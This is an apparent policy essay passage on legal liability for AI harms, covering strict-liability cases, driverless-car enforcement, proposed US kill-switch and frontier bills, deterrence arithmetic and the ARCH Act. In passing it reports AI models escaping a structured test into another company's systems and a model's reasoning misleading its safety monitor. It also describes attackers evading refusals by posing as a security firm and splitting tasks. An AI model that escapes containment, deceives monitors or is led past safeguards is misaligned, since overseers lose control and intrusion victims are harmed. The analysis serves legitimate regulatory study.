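The first important case concerned Joseph Dotterweich, who ran a company in Buffalo, New York, that bought drugs from manufacturers and resold them under its own label. Some of its shipments were mislabelled or adulterated. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction five to four. Justice Frankfurter acknowledged that such a conviction could be hard on a manager but reasoned, much as the Court had in *Balint*, that Congress had chosen to protect the buyers.

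*United States v. Park* (1975) applied the idea to a much larger company. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, and the Food and Drug Administration wrote to Park. A few months later, inspectors found the warehouse cleaner but still with rodents. Park said he had left the matter to subordinates he trusted. The Court upheld his conviction, for which he was fined $50 on each of five counts. Prosecutors had to prove that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation, and that he had failed to do so. An officer can argue in defense that he was "powerless" to prevent the violation.

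Park's fine was trivial, but later defendants have gone to prison. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for Austin and Peter DeCoster, father and son, whose egg company had caused a national salmonella outbreak. They said they had not known the eggs were contaminated. The lead opinion treated them as negligent because they had known of earlier problems on their farms and done too little to fix them.

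The rule in *Park* would fit AI companies quite well, because it places liability on the person with the power to stop the danger. After the Uber test car killed someone, by contrast, prosecutors charged the safety driver. If an AI test got out of control, liability under *Park* would fall on whichever executive could halt the testing programme, rather than on the engineer on call.

If the head of safety risks prosecution whenever a model misbehaves, sensible people may refuse the job, and the company may give it to somebody with a senior title but no budget. A statute should therefore tie liability to actual authority over training, release and shutdown. For officers who did not know of the danger, a fine or a ban from running an AI company is enough. Prison should require knowledge or recklessness, as it should for anybody else.

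### What driverless cars show

Traffic law shows how strict rules can apply to machines. A driver who runs a red light is usually guilty whether or not they saw it. So when a computer is driving, nobody has to ask what it intended, but it is hard to identify who should get the ticket.

Since 1 July 2026, a California police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule has been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). Section 38752 of the California Vehicle Code requires the notice to identify the alleged violation, when and where it happened, and the car's number plate. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* describes the change as the end of a long-standing exemption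 for driverless cars.

A notice is not required to include a fine, but it has force because the manufacturer needs a permit. The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, and the department can revoke the permit if it finds an "unreasonable risk" of accident or injury, a phrase the rules do not define, as Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) notes. The department can also limit a fleet's size, where it drives, how fast, and in what weather, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

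The department used its narrower powers against Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, on 11 November 2026. Three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the incidents followed an earlier restriction and corrections Waymo had made after similar trouble in May. Although nobody had been hurt, the department called the cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from driving themselves on the state's freeways until Waymo proves it has fixed the problem. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo also suspended its freeway service in other states but could still carry passengers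 on ordinary streets.

Waymo's general safety record is very good. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026, Waymo calculated that its cars had 841 fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 per cent. That implies roughly 185 such crashes instead of about 1,025. These are the company's own figures, but an independent study also found that Waymo crashes less often. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, over about 50 million miles.

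The freeway order is still defensible. In an earlier edition of its safety data, Waymo compared its cars with human drivers on surface streets, which is weak evidence about freeways. A car that is safer than a person on average may also still have a dangerous fault that its maker can correct. The best objection is that some passengers who can't take a Waymo on the freeway will ride with a human driver, who may be more likely to crash. The department limited that risk by restricting only the kind of driving that had gone wrong.

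An AI regulator could copy this. If a model that writes software also attacks networks, the regulator could order the developer to cut the model's access to outside computers but let it keep writing software. However, an AI agent that enters a network may leave no sign of who made it or who is running it, whereas police can read a car's number plate. The developer of an open-weight model also cannot update or recall every copy, as Waymo can with its fleet.

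California's permit system might be too slow for AI as well. According to Covington, a manufacturer needs its permit modified whenever it makes any of seven kinds of change, and each modification requires more test miles and documents. Leading AI developers change their models so often that a regulator would have to require permit modifications only for changes likely to affect dangerous capabilities.

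### Choosing the consequence

A regulator needs several powers because each can fail in a different way. If it can only impose fines or close a company, it will often do too little or too much.

| Consequence | What it does well | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Takes the profit out of a breach | A rich company may treat it as a running cost |
| Suspension | Stops the danger quickly and can be limited to one function | The danger may return when the suspension ends |
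| Loss of licence | Removes a company that nobody can trust | Customers lose products that may be mostly safe |
| Forced removal of a capability | Leaves the useful parts of the model running | Retraining may bring the capability back |
| Destruction of the model | Ends the risk from the company's own copies | Other people's copies survive, and the evidence may not |
| Prison | Reaches people whom a company's fine would not touch | It is slow, and unfair without proof of fault |

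Losing a licence can end a business. Cruise, once Waymo's main rival in San Francisco, lost its permits to deploy cars and to test them without a driver, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. California suspended the permits in October 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis the following year.

Regulators have also ordered companies to destroy models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete facial recognition software developed with its customers' pictures. The order suited that case because the company would otherwise have kept benefiting from photographs it should not have used. Deleting a model that has broken into a network is riskier, so the regulator should first take a sealed copy in case investigators need to run it again to find out why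 it acted as it did.

### The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act

Two bipartisan bills introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 would let federal officials suspend AI models. Neither bill would require officials to prove fault before ordering a company to stop.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced by the Republican Jay Obernolte, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million would have to publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they followed it. Those that have spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would also need a licensed outside body to assess, at least every six months, whether the plan is good enough. This assessment addresses the case where a developer passes the audit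 by following a bad plan.

The bill would protect these outside bodies from nearly all lawsuits. A victim could sue one only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence. This would probably make it easier to find organisations willing to do the work, but an assessor that carelessly approved a dangerous model would risk little beyond losing its licence.

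The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The term broadly means a present or impending risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage. A provisional order could take effect before the full finding and would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. The order would also cover versions the company had retrained and new models trained largely on the suspended model's output, so a developer couldn't avoid it by renaming a slightly altered model.

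A developer that broke the bill's main reporting and audit rules could face a fine of up to $1 million a day, and one that disobeyed an emergency order up to $10 million a day. These fines require no proof of fault, although the ban on misleading statements in a developer's safety reports applies only to statements made knowingly. Only people who wilfully violate an emergency order, or get others to do so, face prison, for up to ten years. It is sensible to require fault there, because someone who has read an order to stop and carries on can hardly claim to have misunderstood what the model was.

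The AI Kill Switch Act is simpler. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing. They would have to be able to stop a system running, cut off particular users and shut the system down completely. California already expects something similar of robotaxi companies, which have two minutes to direct their cars out of an area that emergency officials have closed.

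The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to use these controls if the department determined that a serious incident had occurred. The company could face penalties of up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an order. The department would not have to prove fault, but would have to consider the company's culpability and good faith when setting the amount. A company that corrected a trivial or technical violation within 30 days of discovering it would not be in breach.

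The definition of an incident is the bill's weakest part, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face during a structured test, so the bill might not cover the event that prompted it. A court could find that an escaped model is outside the exclusion for red-teaming, which the bill defines as taking place in a "controlled environment". But "other structured testing" has no such limit. Excluding only events that stay inside the test environment would solve the problem. The definition also brings back the question of what a machine was thinking, because it counts a system's concealment of its own "intention" as an incident. It lists concealment of the system's actions too, which is much easier to prove from logs.

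Both bills were still under consideration in mid-September 2026, when WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* described substantial action as unlikely in the near term. The House had one more week of work before breaking until after the November elections.

### How large a fine has to be

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic reasoning in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it expects to gain more than it loses. If the breach gains *G*, the chance of being caught is *p* and the fine is *F*, the company expects to lose *p* × *F*, so the fine deters it only if

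*F* > *G* ÷ *p*.

Suppose a developer gains $500 million by skipping safety tests and releasing a model ahead of its rivals, and regulators catch such breaches one time in four. The fine must exceed $2 billion ($500 million ÷ 0.25) to make the breach unprofitable on average. If regulators only took back the $500 million, the developer would keep it three times out of four and come out $375 million ahead on average.

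The maximum fines in the two bills would take very different times to reach $2 billion for a single continuing violation.

| Breach | Maximum fine per day | Days needed to reach $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, reporting and audit rules | $1 million | 2,000 |
| AI Kill Switch Act, ordinary violation | $2 million | 1,000 |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | $10 million | 200 |
| AI Kill Switch Act, defying an order | $20 million | 100 |

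Fines deter defiance of an order better than the last two rows suggest. The regulator is already watching the company and will almost certainly notice, so the fine only has to exceed the gain. A fine of $20 million a day reaches $500 million in 25 days.

Ordinary breaches are harder to deter. If the developer skips its tests for a month and then complies, the most it can pay at $2 million a day is $60 million. If it has a one-in-four chance of being caught, it can expect to pay at most $15 million, while it gains $500 million from the breach.

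A longer breach doesn't necessarily make a daily fine a better deterrent, because the developer's gain may grow along with the fine. If the developer earns its $500 million evenly over a year, it makes about $1.4 million a day, and the daily fine would have to exceed about $5.5 million to deter it. A fine of $2 million a day would be too small, however long the breach lasted.

Even a fine of $20 million a day comes to only $7.3 billion a year. If the fine were the only consequence, a company that earned more than that from a model, after running costs, could profit by ignoring a shutdown order. This is why it matters that wilful defiance could also lead to prison under the FRONTIER Act, and that the bill requires the court to order the company to comply.

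A legislature can close the gap by setting fines as a share of turnover, as the European Union does. A fine of 7 per cent on a turnover of $30 billion would be $2.1 billion. The legislature can also make detection more likely. If audits raised the chance of catching a breach from one in four to one in two, the necessary fine would fall to $1 billion, which is a good reason to fund inspectors.

This calculation assumes that somebody at the company weighed the profit against the risk, which may happen when a company decides to skip a test but rarely happens when an engineer misreads an alarm. It also conflicts with the principle that heavier penalties should require more fault. A fine of four times the gain makes up for the breaches that nobody catches, but it is harsh on a company that made an honest mistake and reported it. The regulator could take back the gain without proof of fault, and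 fine the company a multiple of it only if the company knew about the breach, was reckless or hid it.

### Preventing the breach by design

A fine won't deter a thief who expects never to be found, and it can't undo the theft of a hospital's records. Developers can make a breach less likely by checking who gets access, training a model to refuse, leaving dangerous material out of its training data and monitoring its use. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 indicates that all four measures help but none is reliable alone.

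Access checks limit a model's strongest abilities to customers whose identity and purpose the developer has verified. These checks can keep out casual criminals, but a verified customer may have a dishonest employee or a stolen password. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu notes that the US Commerce Department has also used its export-control powers to restrict access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities.

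Refusal training is cheap and stops many simple requests, but determined people get round it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks, and defeated most of them more than 90 per cent of the time by adapting their methods to each one. Developers have had more success by adding separate filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its experts had needed about ten minutes to find a general way past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. This is progress, but the institute had still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

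Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is the most promising protection for weights that anyone can download. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered texts related to biological weapons out of the training data for fairly small models. The models still lacked this knowledge after the researchers retrained them on 300 million tokens of the missing material, and the filtering did no noticeable harm to their other abilities. But they could still use dangerous information if a person or a search tool supplied it in the prompt. The method would also work less well for hacking. A developer can leave out papers on disease-causing viruses without much loss, but a model trained without material on software faults will be bad at fixing them.

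Developers monitor usage for suspicious patterns across many requests. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its programming agent to attack about 30 organisations, and believed the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers had got past the model's refusals by pretending to work for a security firm and splitting the job into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic banned their accounts and warned the victims, but the group had already broken into a few of its targets. The test intrusions of 2026 exposed other weaknesses. Staff at OpenAI let a test continue after an alarm, and Mythos 5's written reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor.

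Monitoring, access checks and kill switches stop working once the weights are on somebody else's computer. So a law should require the most testing and data filtering before an irreversible release, and can allow more risk from a model its developer can monitor and switch off.

Prevention still needs the threat of punishment, because filters slow a product down and checks turn customers away. A licence could require these protections and let the regulator fine a developer that allows them to lapse, even if nobody has yet broken into anything. The law should specify how hard a model must be to misuse, require testing by people outside the company, and let the developer choose the technique. A 2023 statute requiring refusal training would now mandate one of the weaker methods available.

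Under the rule against models that can break into networks, the developer should answer for the model until the weights leave its control, the deployer for the connections it gives the model, and anyone who holds a copy for that copy. The small web-hosting firm would therefore answer for its forgotten file. Because the firm gained nothing from the file, there would be no profit to take back and no reason to multiply a fine. The regulator should take a sealed copy as evidence, order the firm to delete all remaining copies and, if the firm had never checked its servers, impose a modest fine.

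## Using strict liability for harm instead of a ban, or alongside it

Licences, fines and suspensions all depend on officials deciding which models are too dangerous. A legislature could instead leave that decision to the people who hold the models and make them strictly liable. Anyone could then keep a model that can break into networks, but they would have to pay for the harm it did, however careful they had been. This liability is milder than a strict criminal offence. It may work better than a ban when a developer knows more than a regulator about what a model is worth, but it works badly when the developer can't pay.

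### Dangerous activities and defective products

A victim who can't prove carelessness has two main ways to claim. The older comes from *Rylands v Fletcher*, an 1868 House of Lords decision. Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. The water burst through disused shafts beneath it and flooded Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had not been careless himself, but he had to pay, because anyone who brings onto their land something likely to do mischief if it escapes must keep it in "at his peril". English judges have since narrowed the rule. It now applies only to extraordinary uses of land and doesn't compensate personal injury, so a court would have to extend it to cover software.

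American courts impose strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting. They generally ask whether the activity is very dangerous even when people take reasonable care, and whether it is uncommon. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that developing the most advanced AI belongs in this group. Few companies train such models, but millions of people use them, so a court could call the activity rare or common depending on whether it focused on training or use. The Harvard economist Steven Shavell argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018) that courts should drop the second test. That seems right, because a danger that care can't remove doesn't become more acceptable when more people create it.

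The other route is to claim for a defective product.

| | Abnormally dangerous activity | Defective product |
|---|---|---|
| What the victim must prove | The defendant carried on an activity that the court accepts as abnormally dangerous, and the danger caused the harm | The product was defective, and the defect caused the harm |
| What the victim need not prove | Carelessness or a defect | Carelessness |
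| Who usually pays | Whoever carries on the activity | The manufacturer, and sometimes an importer or seller |

The choice between liability for defective products and liability for abnormally dangerous activities matters most when a model works as its maker intended. Suppose a company sells a hacking model to security firms, and a dishonest employee at one of them uses it to rob a bank. The model isn't obviously defective, because it was built to break into networks. To show a defect, the bank would have to argue that the model should have had better safeguards. If a court treated supplying such models as abnormally dangerous, the bank wouldn't need to show a defect, although the company could still argue that the employee's crime, not the model, caused the loss.

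### The new European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually known as the new Product Liability Directive, extends product liability to software. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that cloud services also count as products, and that the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

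Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider, among other things, how the product might change as it learns and whether it meets security requirements. A server-repair tool that attacks a hospital would almost certainly fail this test, but the hospital couldn't claim because only human beings can. A patient could claim if surgeons injured her because the tool had wiped her allergy records. If the tool had only leaked the records, she would have to rely on privacy law.

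She would still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once she has a plausible case, a court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, and will presume a defect if the developer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must also presume a defect or causal link that she has shown to be likely. The developer can rebut these presumptions, but it can't limit its liability by contract or pay her less because a criminal also contributed to the harm.

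A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. This defence could matter a great deal for AI, because a developer might use it for a capability that no existing test could reveal. The developer's own ignorance isn't enough, and the relevant time includes any period when it still controlled the product, such as by being able to update it. Governments may remove the defence for particular kinds of product if they can justify doing so.

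Many people may have to wait for these rights. An injured person generally can't enforce a directive against a company until their government has put it into national law. By June 2026 only Hungary had adopted such a law, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The European Commission withdrew its separate planned directive on AI liability in 2025, according to Micallef Grimaud's *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026). The United Kingdom is further behind, because its Law Commission is still consulting on whether to treat software as a product.

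### Why care is not enough

Strict liability compensates victims, but the best economic argument for it concerns what companies do before any harm occurs. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares the two rules by how well they reduce losses from accidents. Shavell's survey of the subject, *Liability for Accidents* (2005), distinguishes how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. Strict liability controls both, whereas negligence law mostly controls how carefully they do it.

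Suppose a developer would gain $35 million by releasing a model. The model has a 10 per cent chance of causing a loss of $1,000 million to other people, and precautions costing $10 million would cut that chance to 3 per cent. The precautions are worthwhile, because they reduce the expected loss from $100 million to $30 million. But even with them, the release would cost $40 million, counting the expected loss, and bring in only $35 million, so it would be better not to release the model.

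Under negligence law, a developer that takes the precautions owes its victims nothing. It keeps 35 − 10 = $25 million, so it releases the model and leaves other people to bear the remaining risk. Under strict liability its expected gain is

value of the release − cost of care − expected liability = 35 − 10 − 30 = −$5 million,

so it holds the model back.

In principle, a court could find that releasing the model at all was negligent. Shavell explains that courts rarely consider this because they would have to work out what the activity was worth to the defendant, which is much harder than checking whether the defendant took a particular precaution. Under strict liability, the court only has to measure the harm. The developer, which knows what the release is worth, can weigh that against the damages it expects to pay.

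All this assumes that the developer can pay. If it has only $300 million, it can't lose more than that, however large the judgment. Its expected liability after taking care is 3 per cent of $300 million, or $9 million. It expects to gain $16 million, so it releases the model after all. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gave an early formal account of it.

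| Rule | Developer's assets | Expected gain, in $ million | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 1,000 | 35 − 10 = 25 | Releases with care |
| Strict liability | 1,000 | 35 − 10 − 30 = −5 | Holds back |
| Strict liability | 300 | 35 − 10 − 9 = 16 | Releases with care |
| Strict liability | 120 | 35 − 12 = 23 | Releases without care |
| Negligence | 120 | 35 − 10 = 25 | Releases with care |

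In the last two rows, surprisingly, a developer with $120 million takes less care under strict liability than under negligence. Under strict liability, precautions would cut its expected liability from $12 million to $3.6 million, saving $8.4 million, but they cost $10 million. Under negligence, the same precautions remove its liability and save it the full $12 million. So a legislature that replaced negligence with strict liability, without making sure that companies could pay, might make the poorest developers more dangerous.

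### Insurance, punitive damages and bans

The obvious remedy is to require developers to buy liability insurance. The developer with $300 million wouldn't buy full cover voluntarily, because it would cost about $30 million and save the developer only the $9 million it expects to lose. If the law required full cover, the developer would expect to lose $5 million on the release and would decide against it, as a richer developer would.

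This works only if insurers can see how careful the developer is. If they can't, a fully insured developer has no reason to spend $10 million on precautions, and insurers that expect this will charge a premium of $100 million. A developer whose release is worth $120 million would pay the premium and skip the precautions. Insurers would therefore need access to test results and logs, which would make them something like private inspectors.

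A legislature could instead bar companies that don't have enough money of their own. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this may keep out companies whose activities are worth having. If the careful release were worth $60 million instead of $35 million, society would be $20 million better off with it. A requirement to have $1 billion in assets would stop a start-up from making the release, but a $30 million insurance premium would not.

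Insurers may refuse to cover the largest losses. For nuclear power, the United States addressed this with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the industry's liability at the most insurance it can get. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that the cap doesn't limit the danger itself, but they see such caps as a way to encourage AI developers to adopt strict safety standards. In the example, a rich developer with a $300 million cap would act as if it had only $300 million. Its expected liability would fall to $9 million, and it would release the model. A cap therefore makes sense only if a regulator also controls the risk directly, as nuclear regulators do.

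The government could also charge developers for the risk in advance. A developer that can't pay $1 billion after an accident may well be able to pay a tax of $30 million before one. But to set that tax, the government would have to know that the chance of an accident was 3 per cent, whereas a court applying strict liability only has to measure the damage.

#### Weil's proposal

None of these remedies deals with a disaster too large for anyone to pay for, or one that leaves no courts to order payment. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in such cases. He would make developers pay for that risk earlier by adding punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that they had taken it.

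Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of causing an accident that costs $100 million, and a one in 50,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $20 million, but the developer will never pay it. If a court adds punitive damages to the smaller accident, they have to be

$20 million ÷ 0.02 = $1,000 million

for the developer to take the larger risk into account.

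Shavell allows punitive damages for a different reason, to make up for harm that nobody traces to its source, much as a fine has to make up for undetected breaches. Under Weil's approach, a developer would pay extra for a disaster that didn't happen, even if it had hidden nothing and was certain to pay for the accident.

American law would have to change considerably. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the proposal, says the two main faults of current law are the requirement to prove negligence and the tight limits on punitive damages. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in this example is ten times. Some states also forbid insurance against punitive damages, as Shavell notes. This is a problem for Weil's framework, which also includes compulsory insurance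 that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026).

The punitive damages depend on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows. If it were one in 500 instead of one in 50,000, the damages would be $100 billion. A jury would have no reliable way to choose between those probabilities, and few developers could pay $100 billion.

Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making the catastrophe less likely. If the developer halved the chance of the $100 million accident and did nothing else, it would expect to pay $10 million in punitive damages for a risk that still costs $20 million. Weil acknowledged this danger in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would set the largest awards for accidents whose prevention would also make the catastrophe less likely. An agent that escapes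 from a test and breaks into a company might qualify, but a chatbot that gives bad tax advice probably would not.

#### What the sums imply for bans

A ban would also have stopped the release worth $35 million, even if the developer had only $300 million. But it would also stop a release worth $60 million, which society ought to want. To tell the two apart, the regulator has to know how much each is worth, how dangerous it is and what precautions cost. Strict liability lets the developer use its own information to make that judgment, provided it can pay if it is wrong. The case for a ban is therefore strongest where the possible loss is far greater than anyone's assets or insurance.

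### The ARCH Act, clause by clause

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a template bill for American state legislatures called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act. It would make the largest developers strictly liable for disasters. The institute argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) that victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is inside a few companies' laboratories.

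The Act applies only to catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness for at least 500 people, more than $1 billion of property damage, or "significant disruption" of critical infrastructure. Deaths and injuries can come from one event or add up over 12 months across all of a developer's models, so the Act would cover a chatbot that contributed to 100 separate suicides in a year. But one victim's family might have to prove 99 other deaths, and if there were only 98, they would have to prove negligence or a defect instead. By contrast, the bill that failed in Illinois would have protected careless developers only when the harm was large enough. The Act's infrastructure test has no numerical threshold, so it is unclear whether an attack on one hospital would count.

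To be a "frontier AI developer", a company must have carried out or directed a training run of more than 10^26 operations. It must also develop, maintain or control a "frontier AI model", meaning one that can work in at least two areas of human thinking and could cause catastrophic harm. The bill applies the computing threshold to the developer, although the institute's summary describes it as a test of the model. The bill would therefore cover a small but dangerous model only if the company responsible for it had also trained a huge one at some point. The capability test adds little once a model has caused catastrophic harm, because the model was evidently able to cause it.

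Under the ARCH Act, a developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. California's AB 316 bars only the argument about autonomy. Foreseeability would matter under the ARCH Act only for models with open weights.

The bill declares that developing, training and releasing these models is abnormally dangerous, so victims don't have to argue about whether the activity is uncommon. The developer is then liable for all the catastrophic harm its model causes, however careful it was. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, a victim can collect the whole sum from any of them. Suppose one developer trained a model and another made it better at hacking, and a court would assign $1.5 billion of a $2 billion loss to the first and $500 million to the second. If the second developer is bankrupt, the first pays the full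 $2 billion.

Under the bill, a developer that publishes a model's weights is liable for five years for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from any use of the model, or of any model derived from it. This may be more lenient than the general rule, which has no time limit and doesn't require the harm to be foreseeable. The bill doesn't specify which rule applies if an open model causes an unforeseeable disaster, or a foreseeable one in the sixth year. The five-year limit is also odd, since people may still be building better tools around the weights long after it ends.

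The Act exempts everyone except frontier developers, so victims can sue deployers, hosting companies, users and universities only under other laws. The exemption covers a company that retrains an open model to attack networks, if it has never done a training run large enough to make it a frontier developer. It also covers the deployer that could have blocked a repair tool's internet access for $500. The institute defends the exemption by arguing that large developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses that can't test or fix the model. The bill voids such contracts, which addresses that problem better than exempting deployers who were in the best position to prevent the harm.

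Victims could sue individually or as a group within six years of discovering the injury. A state's attorney general could also seek penalties of up to $5 million per "violation", or more where critical infrastructure is involved. But the bill doesn't prohibit developers from doing anything, so it is unclear what a violation would be.

The bill's most serious omission is that it doesn't require developers to carry insurance. It applies only to enormous losses, which developers are least able to pay for. If a model caused $200 billion of damage and its developer had $50 billion, the victims would bear three-quarters of the loss, and the developer would have made its decision with only a quarter of the loss in mind. The bill does cover parent companies that manage the developer's work from day to day, so a rich company couldn't avoid liability by moving its riskiest work to a poor subsidiary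 that it ran itself. It exempts passive investors and lenders. It doesn't require developers to set money aside, and it doesn't mention punitive damages. It also uses the term "high-capability AI model" in its clauses on open weights and exemptions without defining it.

### Objections and replies

#### Open models

Critics can fairly say that five years of liability would end the release of powerful open models, because developers can't recall published weights. Small companies and independent researchers would then lose tools they can run and study themselves. The European Union's directive (2024) excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so as not to hamper innovation or research, according to its preamble.

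Supporters of the ARCH Act can reply that developers should think hardest about releases that nobody can reverse. The Act also does not apply to most open models, because it covers only those that could cause a catastrophe. This reply is convincing for a rich American developer, but less so for a foreign one with no assets in the United States, which could publish its weights and ignore any court judgment against it. The Act might then push open development towards the companies from which victims are least likely to collect damages.

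#### Innovation

Shavell's sums include only what a release is worth to the developer, but a good model may be worth much more to other people. Suppose the careful release also gives the public $50 million of benefits that the developer can't charge for, such as new medical research. Society would gain $45 million from the release, but under strict liability the developer would lose $5 million and so wouldn't go ahead.

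The usual reply is that a government that wants the research should pay for it, rather than leave accident victims to subsidise it. Clear rules may also help new products. According to the preamble to the European directive, stronger and more certain rights to compensation will encourage people to adopt AI. That is plausible for software that businesses and patients are nervous about using, but it is harder to believe that such rights would encourage a developer to publish a model that could cause billions of dollars of damage.

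#### Proof of cause

Under strict liability, a plaintiff doesn't have to prove fault but must still prove causation. If terrorists used a model to help make a biological weapon, the developer would argue that the terrorists could have made it using textbooks. Courts traditionally make a defendant pay for all of the harm if the probability that it caused the harm is above 50 per cent, and for none of it otherwise. If a developer expects that probability always to be just below 50 per cent, liability gives it no reason to take care.

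Shavell describes an alternative in which defendants pay in proportion to the likelihood that they were the cause. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of an attack without the model's help, and the model adds another 1 per cent. If an attack happens, there is a one in three chance that the model was responsible, so the developer pays a third of a $1,000 million loss. Its expected liability is

3 per cent × $333 million ≈ $10 million,

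which equals the extra 1 per cent risk of a $1,000 million loss. The method gives developers the right incentive if courts can estimate the percentages, but for a kind of attack that has never happened they would be guessing.

The ARCH Act doesn't adopt this method or otherwise help victims prove causation. Its companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, is better on evidence. It would make developers keep test results, logs and incident reports for six years. If a developer couldn't produce these records, a court deciding whether the model was defective could assume they would have counted against the developer. The ARCH Act should include the same duty and extend the assumption to causation.

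#### Careless victims

Victims can often prevent break-ins themselves, but a hospital that expects full compensation has less reason to fix its security holes. Shavell would refuse compensation to victims who failed to take reasonable care, and the European directive lets courts reduce it. The ARCH Act has no provision on careless victims, although a court might apply the ordinary rules anyway.

### When to use a ban, liability or both

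In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil replies to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who would use liability mainly to fill gaps until governments regulate AI properly. Each side is right about some models, because liability suits risks that a developer can judge and pay for, but a catastrophe that nobody can pay for has to be prevented.

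| Example | Can the developer reverse it? | Could anyone pay for the harm? | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding assistant on the developer's own servers sometimes deletes customers' files | Yes | Yes, the developer | Liability alone |
| A hacking model that only verified security firms can use online | Mostly, by cutting off access | Yes, with insurance | A licence, compulsory insurance and strict liability |
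| A start-up wants to publish the weights of the same model | No | Only part of it | A ban on publishing, plus strict liability if the weights get out |
| A model could help an amateur start a pandemic | No | No | A ban outside a few secure laboratories, plus liability for smaller accidents |

Reversibility matters because liability lets the developer decide whether to take the risk. If the developer of the coding assistant underestimates that risk, it will pay for some lost files and correct the fault. If the start-up underestimates it, the weights will already be on thousands of computers by the time anyone sues.

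Liability is still useful alongside a ban, because a ban doesn't compensate anyone and regulators miss things. It also gives licensed developers a reason to take precautions that the regulator hasn't thought of. But lawsuits are an expensive way to deal with small losses. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar that victims receive.

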